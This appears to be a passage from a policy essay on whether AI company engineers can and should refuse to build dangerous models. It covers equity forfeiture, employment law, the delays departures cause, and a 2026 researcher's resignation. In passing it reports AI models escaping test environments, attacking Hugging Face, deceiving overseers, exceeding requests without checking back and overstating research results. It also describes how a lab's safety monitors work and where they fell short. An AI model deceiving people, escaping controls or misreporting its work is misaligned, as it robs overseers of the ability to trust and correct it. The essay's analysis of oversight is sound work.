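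These employees had reached a harsher conclusion about particular models than any outside panel had, and they had better evidence. Yet they still worked there when Axios described them, so something other than disbelief kept at least these employees from refusing. "Many" could mean a few dozen or most of the research staff, and some of them may leave later.

Their position may also be more consistent than it looks. Someone can think a model is too dangerous to release and still think the company should build and study it, much as most American physicists in the 1980s opposed deploying missile defences but supported laboratory research on them. Staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, a policy that would let an employee who objects to release go on training the model with a fairly clear conscience.

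Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The model can still escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did when it attacked Hugging Face, or help to build a more capable successor. If an expert panel ruled only against releasing a model, the people who train it would have no reason to stop. To give them one, the panel would have to judge whether the training itself was too dangerous.

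## What refusal costs the individual, and what the law protects

An engineer who refuses to help train a model she considers too dangerous will probably lose her job, whether she resigns or her employer dismisses her. Most existing law would do little to help her, because it protects people who report a danger much better than people who refuse to contribute to it.

### Pay, visas and silence

Much of an AI engineer's pay comes in shares, which averaged about £1.5 million per employee at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025. Shares usually vest, or become the employee's own, over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Suppose an engineer joins with shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she forfeits $3 million, or $9 million if the share price has tripled. Refusing therefore costs more as the company succeeds, and an engineer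 who thinks AI is advancing too fast may lose the most when investors also believe it is advancing quickly.

She would also keep the quarter that had vested, now worth $3 million. If she can sell those shares, she can live without a salary for years, so leaving may cost her a fortune but cause little hardship. Still, Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that when you earn seven figures, you will "turn your head to a lot of things".

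Duca also thought that many developers now worry about finding another job. Frontier AI staff have scarcer skills than most developers, but an engineer who objects to frontier AI in general has ruled out the employers who would pay most for those skills. If she is on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, she generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country. If her employer was sponsoring her for permanent residence, she may have to repeat part of that process.

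Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity because he would not sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their vested equity.

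Kokotajlo would have lost nothing by resigning quietly and signing. Terms like these still let people refuse, but they keep a refusal from encouraging anyone else, much as Rotblat's promise to say nothing did at Los Alamos. A California law in force since January 2026 now bars the largest AI developers from making contracts that prevent certain staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers. The law does not ban contracts that forbid staff to criticise the company in a newspaper.

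### Reporting and refusing

Employment in most of the United States is at will, which means an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none unless a law or contract forbids it. Legislatures have made many exceptions for people who report wrongdoing and fewer for people who refuse work.

One reason for the difference is that someone who reports a danger gives the authorities information they might not otherwise get, while a quiet refusal gives them none. Another is that someone who reports leaves the decision to the authorities, while someone who refuses has already decided, at least about her own work, and her employer must either pay her for not doing it or find somebody else to do it.

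California protects both reporting and refusing, but in separate clauses of section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, as Advocate Magazine's *Protecting whistleblowers* explains. The reporting clause covers anything the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. The refusal clause, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), covers taking part in an activity "that would result" in a violation. Under that wording, an employee who reports can be reasonably mistaken and still be protected, while one who refuses runs a greater risk of losing protection if a judge later finds the work lawful. Neither clause covers work that is dangerous but legal, which is how most people who refuse to build frontier AI would describe that work.

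### *Pierce v. Ortho*

Courts can also make exceptions to employment at will. *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, is about a doctor who refused to continue a project she thought unethical.

Grace Pierce ran one of three medical research sections at Ortho, a drug company. In spring 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety was in dispute. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and an alternative with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently because the marketing division wanted it.

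Pierce told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. A few weeks later, according to her resignation letter, she learned that he and other managers considered her unfit for promotion. She resigned and sued. The court assumed in her favour that she had lost her job over the drug, but still ruled against her.

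The judges did create a new exception, under which an employer in New Jersey could no longer dismiss someone for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate could come from legislation, regulations, official decisions or earlier court rulings. A professional code of ethics could sometimes qualify too, though not if it served only the profession's own interests. Personal morals could not qualify, and the court wrote that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could determine whether research continued.

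Pierce failed this test partly because she testified that she did not know whether the saccharin was unsafe, only that it was controversial. Her lawyer also did not plan to offer expert evidence that it was dangerous. The judges concluded that she and her supervisor simply had different medical opinions. They also thought the oath's promise never to do harm was too general to forbid laboratory work, especially since Ortho could not test the drug on people without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

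The dissenting judge, Morris Pashman, wanted a trial and listed four more detailed codes that Pierce might have used. One was the 1975 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for research on people, which said doctors should not take part in such research unless they are satisfied that its hazards are predictable. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on these codes. The declaration also makes the court's distinction less clear, because a code that tells doctors to use their own judgment gives professional backing to an individual's doubts.

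The court feared that one objector could stop a project, but when Pierce refused, Ortho took her off the project and kept working on it. By the time she sued, she wanted compensation for losing her job.

### How a verdict could become a legal ground

The majority added that the case would be "far different" if the FDA had rejected the drug and Ortho had insisted on testing it on people anyway. In that example, an outside body's decision on a particular product would have given Pierce's refusal legal protection, even if her beliefs about saccharin had been the same.

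An AI panel without official status could not do the same as easily. The FDA's decisions are binding, and official decisions were on the court's list of sources of public policy. A judge would probably treat the verdict of an unofficial panel, such as an AI version of McMahan's court, as one more expert opinion. The verdict could still help an engineer under a law that protects reasonable beliefs, because she could show that independent specialists had reached the same conclusion.

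A professional code would be a more promising basis for a legal claim if judges accepted it, but states differ on whether it counts. *Preventing the Professional's Impossible Choice* quotes Colorado's Supreme Court as saying that a professional forced to choose between her ethical obligations and her job is in "an intolerable position". New Jersey later became stricter. A nurse named Hitesman, who had lost his job at a care home, relied on the American Nurses Association's code when he sued under the state's whistleblower law. According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Upholds Appellate Division's Decision To Toss Whistleblower Suit*, he lost because a code had to govern the employer, and this one governed only him. The ACM's code has the same weakness, since it binds the society's members and not the companies they work for.

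### The right to refuse dangerous work

Workers have a stronger right to refuse when the job might injure them. In 1974 two maintenance men at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor, because a colleague had recently fallen through it and died. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld the federal rule that protected them. The rule applies only when a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative, and has too little time to call an inspector. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) describes a California rule against dismissing people for refusing work that breaks safety standards, if the violation creates a real and apparent hazard to them or their colleagues.

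An American worker who refuses has to guess whether she meets these conditions, and may not find out until a court decides years later. Canadian workers can get an answer much sooner. Under Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act, a worker who thinks a machine is likely to endanger her or another worker reports it to her supervisor, who must investigate immediately with her and a safety representative present. If she still has reasonable grounds to refuse, the employer must call a government inspector, who investigates and decides in writing whether the work is likely to endanger anyone. Meanwhile, the employer may give the job to someone else only after telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it.

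This is a working example of an outside judgment tied to an individual's right. The worker can require the inspector to rule, whereas Alex Turner spent weeks asking prominent experts for a statement on Google's military work and got very little. The rule about replacements also partly addresses the problem that troubled George the chemist. The employer can still look for someone else, but that person is told of the objection first and can refuse too.

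Both countries' rules cover dangers to workers on the job, but not dangers to the public from what those workers make. A technician could refuse to enter a data centre with exposed wiring, but the rules would not protect a refusal to train a model that might kill members of the public.

An AI version of the Ontario procedure would need an inspector with access to the company's models and plans. It would also be slower. An inspector can often examine a machine in an afternoon and apply safety rules developed over decades, while METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a question about the pace of research. Companies would fiercely resist letting an engineer stop work for that long whenever she objected. The procedure would be more practical if the inspector had already studied the model and only had to decide whether an existing finding covered the engineer's objection.

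### AI law in December 2026

The new laws and bills on AI whistleblowers mostly cover reporting. The table includes two older state laws and a bill on government contractors because they address refusal.

| Law or bill | Status | Does it protect someone who declines to build? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| Section 1102.5, California | In force | Only if the work would break the law |
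| Section 740, New York | In force | Perhaps, if she reasonably believes the work poses a substantial and specific danger to the public |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Protection for AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 | No |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed, not passed by August 2026 | No |
| US contractor bill, S. 4631 | Passed by the Senate, with the House vote postponed on 30 November 2026 | Only if an order would break a law or rule related to a government contract |

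California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower section (reprinted in full by FindLaw) protects certain employees who tell the authorities or a suitable person in the company about a specific and substantial danger. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

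LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the law. It covers reports of a danger only if that danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If no law has been broken, it protects only staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages.

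SB 53 may still indirectly help some people who refuse. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking the framework breaks state law. Section 1102.5 protects people who refuse to take part in breaking state law. An engineer would therefore probably be protected if she refused her manager's order to skip a test that the framework required. An outside reviewer's finding that the company was breaking its framework would strengthen her case. But she would be protected only in refusing the unlawful step, and the company decides what the framework requires.

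New York's Section 740 is probably the best American law for an engineer who thinks her work is dangerous but legal. It protects employees who report, or refuse to take part in, an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The difficulty is that the danger must be specific. A model that has already broken out of its test environment would fit that requirement far better than a forecast that some later model might cause a catastrophe. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main federal proposals on frontier AI would override stronger state laws, so passing one of them should not weaken this protection.

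The EU's AI Office has a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI companies. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally reports back within three months on what it has done. Until 2 August 2026, people who used the channel had no automatic protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The office began enforcing the act that day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, advises employees in the United States to consult a lawyer before using the channel, because any protection they have may depend on a separate procedure with the American financial regulator.

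National law can go further. In 1989 Germany's Federal Labour Court considered a case much like Pierce's. A doctor at a drug company had refused to work on a treatment for vomiting because soldiers might take it in a nuclear war. The court held that employers must take an employee's conscience into account when assigning work, even if others do not share the employee's convictions. An employer could still dismiss the employee if it had no other suitable work to offer.

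**Federal bills.** The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. A worker who won her case could get her job back with double back pay. Companies could not make her waive these rights in a contract. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

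The contractor bill is less well known but does cover refusal. The text in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) would protect contractors' employees who refuse an order to break a law or rule related to a government contract. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the bill seemed to have won a voice vote in the House when a member objected that too few members were present. The bill could help an engineer at a Pentagon contractor if a manager told her to break rules related to the contract, but it would not help her refuse a lawful use of AI that she thought was wrong.

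### Conscience clauses and a right to refuse in the contract

Medicine has laws that protect refusal on moral grounds alone. In 1973, after the US Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion, Congress passed the first of the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church. They protect many health workers who refuse to assist with abortions or sterilisations because of their religious beliefs or moral convictions. A later clause covers any research funded through the federal health department, so it protects some scientists who refuse to work on projects they find immoral. But courts have generally not let individuals sue under these laws, so workers have had to rely on the department to enforce them.

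Britain's Abortion Act 1967 also lets people refuse to "participate" in abortions, except where treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Two senior midwives in Glasgow argued that this covered supervising the staff who cared for abortion patients. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the right to refuse covers only hands-on work. A conscience clause for AI staff would raise the same question about a manager who assigns people to a training run, or an engineer who maintains the computers.

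The staff at Google DeepMind who want a right to refuse are asking for something like a conscience clause. The case for it is that an engineer could turn down a weapons project without giving up her shares or her visa, so refusal would no longer be mainly for people who can do without them. The company would keep a skilled employee and learn early which projects worried its staff. Many employers already reassign people who object, but a contractual right would let an engineer insist on it. Rob Howard, a software developer who runs an AI education company, told IT Brew that asking to be reassigned was "a totally reasonable request".

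Pierce's experience suggests this might not be enough, since Ortho offered her other projects and kept her salary the same. An engineer might likewise keep her job but never get another promotion, and find it hard to prove why. Managers also have good reason to worry that people would invent moral objections to avoid dull assignments. And if everyone with doubts moves to other work, the project's remaining staff may be the people least likely to notice when it goes wrong.

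If employees object to the company's most capable model and have no other project to move to, their contracts could instead reduce what they lose by resigning. For example, shares could keep vesting for a year after an employee resigned over a project that an independent panel had condemned. The engineer who stood to forfeit $9 million would then forfeit $6 million. Because the panel would judge the project and not her sincerity, she could not keep the extra money by faking a moral objection. But some people who already wanted to leave would wait for the panel to condemn their project so they could keep more shares, and colleagues would find it harder to tell why they had resigned. The company would also have a new reason to withhold evidence against the project from the panel.

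## Whether refusal slows or changes a project

An engineer's refusal to work on an AI project could slow or change it in three ways. The company loses the engineer's work. The public and lawmakers may become alarmed and put pressure on the company. And a company that expects engineers to refuse may change its plans so that they stay.

### Fewer people to do the work

A company that loses researchers can hire others, as the older chemist warned George. Suppose 10% of the researchers on a project leave, and the company replaces 80% of them with people who are 10% less productive. The project then has

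0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.972

of the labour it had before, a loss of 2.8%.

Progress would probably fall by less than that. Researchers also depend on computing power, which the company still has, and some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for the same machines. A simple model of this raises labour to a power below one. If output rises with the square root of labour, it falls by about 1.4%, and a year-long project takes about five days longer. If AI does more of the work and the exponent is only 0.2, output falls by about 0.6% and the project takes about two days longer.

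All these inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on how many people leave and who they are. In every row below, the replacements are 10% less productive than the people they replace.

| Who leaves | Share replaced | Labour lost | Output lost (exponent 0.5) | Output lost (exponent 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of researchers | 80% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 10% of researchers, who did 30% of the work | 20% | 25% | 13% | 5.5% |
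| Half of all researchers | 20% | 41% | 23% | 10% |

The second row represents scarce specialists and the third a mass exit. After a mass exit, the company would struggle to find replacements, because most people with the right experience would have just left or work for a rival. With an exponent of 0.5, the year-long project would take more than three and a half months longer. This estimate could be too low, since the formula assumes any researcher can partly stand in for any other. If only four people know how to keep a huge training run from failing and all four leave, the run may stop until somebody else learns.

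The effect of a departure on the industry as a whole also depends on where the person goes. When Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the industry lost no staff. A company that fills a vacancy by hiring from a rival passes the loss on to that rival.

A company's own safety decisions can delay a project longer than the delay in the first row of the table. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An employee who can help bring about such a decision may slow a project more by staying than by joining the 10%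 who leave.

Losing safety staff could slow a project or speed it up. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra, then OpenAI's newest and most capable model, had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. If the people who run such evaluations resigned, the next model might be delayed, or managers might settle for a less thorough evaluation.

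### When AI does the research

McMahan's proposal for a court has an appendix on military robots. He accepts that robots may be able to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians better than human soldiers do, as their supporters often say. But he knows of nobody who claims that robots would be better at telling a just war from an unjust one, or who has proposed a robot that armies could use only in just wars. The court is supposed to restrain governments by making soldiers less willing to fight. A government with robots would need fewer willing soldiers, so the court's verdicts would restrain it less.

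AI companies are automating their own research, which could weaken their staff's leverage in the same way. In the table, if half the researchers leave, output falls by 23% with the higher exponent and 10% with the lower one. Unlike soldiers, engineers are helping to build their own replacements. An AI system that does research might also refuse some work, because companies train their models to decline certain requests. But the company chooses which requests, and it can retrain a model that declines too much.

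Companies' figures suggest that this automation is well under way. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. A year later Amodei said the share at Anthropic was about 90%. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. According to Lehane, OpenAI's agents can do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

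However, the share of code that AI writes can exaggerate how replaceable engineers are, because somebody still has to decide what to build and check that it works. Epoch AI, a research group, tested a harder part of the job in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so a company relying on them would have needed a person to catch the errors. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

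For now, the people who invent methods and judge results are probably the hardest to replace. Their leverage could rise for a while, because if AI does nine of a project's ten steps, the whole project depends on the person who does the tenth. Once AI can do that step too, the person loses this leverage. An engineer who waits for a worse project before refusing may find that her refusal has little effect by then.

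### What followed Coxon's resignation

Coxon's departure cost Anthropic one researcher out of a staff of thousands, but his explanation reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Five days later he was on national television, as ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) records. By then the heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slower pace. Several related events had come before his resignation, though:

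| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke out of tests and into real computer systems |
| July | More than 1,200 AI company employees, and Amodei, sign "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has slowed its training |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |
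| 12 September | Amodei calls for a global slowdown, and other leaders agree |
| 29 September | Senators say that talks on a safety bill have stalled |

Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Three other company leaders, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, publicly agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest companies came to support the idea within nine hours.

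Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", which would place most of his change of mind before Coxon left. He had also signed the July statement. He thought swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, which gave him a separate reason for urgency (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). But a chief executive has an obvious interest in not appearing to yield to someone who has just quit, so his account isn't conclusive.

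The timing still suggests that Coxon had some influence. The summer's incidents had led OpenAI to slow down on its own, but company leaders did not make a joint call until four days after his posts, when the press was asking every company about the posts. Even if the incidents had already changed the leaders' minds, his resignation may well have determined when they spoke and how many of them did.

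OpenAI's statement of 9 September is harder to credit to Coxon. Lehane endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had declined to support. All four had already passed the state legislature, and a detailed policy document probably takes more than a day to prepare. Lehane attributed the company's change to "the recent jump in capabilities" and did not mention Coxon.

**Lawmakers.** The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) makes the strongest claim for the effect of Coxon's resignation. According to the article, Congress had ignored earlier warnings from people such as Leike and Hinton, but Coxon's post united three senators with very different views behind one bill. It suggests that he succeeded because Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed his account within hours.

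The dates do not support giving Coxon so much credit. On 10 September, two days after the post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Senators rarely negotiate a bill from scratch in two days. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that disagreements had returned, so the senators had presumably been arguing for some time. Senator Bernie Sanders had also been pressing the companies before Coxon left. TechSpot notes that he threatened Senate action just over a week before OpenAI announced its August slowdown. After the resignation, he cited Coxon's concerns in support of pausing AI development. The Straits Times reports that he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists.

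Coxon did get lawmakers' attention. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that alarm about AI grew after he resigned, and that AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September, after the company leaders' calls. Senators were then discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But by 29 September the senators leading the talks, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, said the talks had stalled and no committee would act before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). By early December Congress had passed none of the main proposals on frontier AI.

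The leaders' agreement was also harder to carry out than to announce. By 16 September the industry was openly divided over a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within about two weeks of Altman's endorsement.

Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents probably strengthened each other. A warning that AI could escape human control sounds more credible when models have just broken out of their tests, and an incident report is more alarming when someone who trained such models gives up his career over the danger. The effect of the next resignation is therefore hard to predict. An engineer who resigns when there have been no recent incidents, and with no colleague willing to confirm her account, cannot count on the same reaction.

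### Whether companies change plans to keep their staff

McMahan hoped that governments would avoid unjust wars because they expected soldiers to refuse. A company could make the same calculation. With the exponent of 0.5 used above, losing one researcher in ten would delay a year-long project by about five days, so a company would be unlikely to accept a month's pause to keep those researchers. Losing half its researchers would delay the project by more than three and a half months, so a company that expected this would lose less time by accepting the pause.

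The clearest example of such a threat at a frontier AI company was over the dismissal of a chief executive, not over dangerous work. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to bring him back. Employees with safety objections have never come close to that combination of numbers and outside job offers.

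The evidence on moral objections is mixed. Google gave up Project Maven partly to prevent a staff rebellion, but signed its 2026 military contract despite another protest. Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. It evidently thought it could keep enough of its staff, or that the change was worth losing some.

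The prospect of refusal may deter projects more often than the public record shows. If executives drop an idea because they expect their best engineers to object, the public is unlikely to hear about it. Executives who expect objections can also tell staff less about what the company is building, which makes it harder for staff to know when they have good reason to refuse.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful comparison because the company gave a different reason for it. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. OpenAI had a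 commercial reason to release it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

There is no public evidence that staff had threatened to leave over the model. In August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its own tests therefore seem to explain the decision better than fear of refusal. But the company was under intense scrutiny by late September, and executives may have worried about how the public and their own researchers would react if they released a model that had failed. If they did hope to keep their safety staff, they failed to keep David Robinson, who left within days.

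Shelving the model did not stop the work either, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A failed test delayed the product and presumably led to some repairs. That would satisfy an engineer who thinks the project is unsafe but fixable, but one who thinks nobody should build such models would have gained only a delay of a few weeks.

### If the most careful people leave

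Refusal could also make a project more dangerous by reducing the share of careful researchers who work on it. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them especially careful. If 100 of those 300 resign and the company hires 80 replacements, of whom 12 are equally careful, the careful share falls from 30% to about 22% (212 of 980). By the earlier calculation, the same departures might delay a year-long project by only five days.

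The change could matter in small groups. If the company picks five researchers at random to review a risky decision, the chance that none of them is especially careful rises from about 17% (0.70^5) to about 30% (0.784^5). These figures are invented, and a company can choose reviewers for their caution instead, but the example shows how a departure too small to slow a project could still weaken its checks.

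OpenAI's monitoring system relies on staff judgment. When automated monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the company's safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An understaffed team, or one with too few cautious members, may be quicker to decide that an alarm is false.

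Some events at OpenAI are consistent with this worry. Many of its safety staff left in 2024, and in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. More cautious staff might have pressed for wider coverage before the attack on Hugging Face. But nobody has shown that the people who left would have pressed for this, or that managers would have listened.

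There is also evidence against it. OpenAI slowed its training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two years after those departures, so it still had people who could find serious problems and persuade executives to act. It also committed considerable computing power to new monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much as the monitored models do. At Anthropic, two employees publicly agreed with Coxon soon after he resigned. In November, many employees of both companies still thought their strongest models were too dangerous to release, which would be surprising if most of the careful people had left.

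A resignation can make the remaining staff more willing to speak, much as Milgram's volunteers refused more easily after others had. It can also move a careful person somewhere more useful. Benton can no longer argue against a decision in an Anthropic meeting, but METR is small enough that one experienced researcher can noticeably improve how well it checks the companies. The risk from resigning is greatest when careful people leave quietly for unrelated work, because the project loses their caution and nobody outside gains from what they know.
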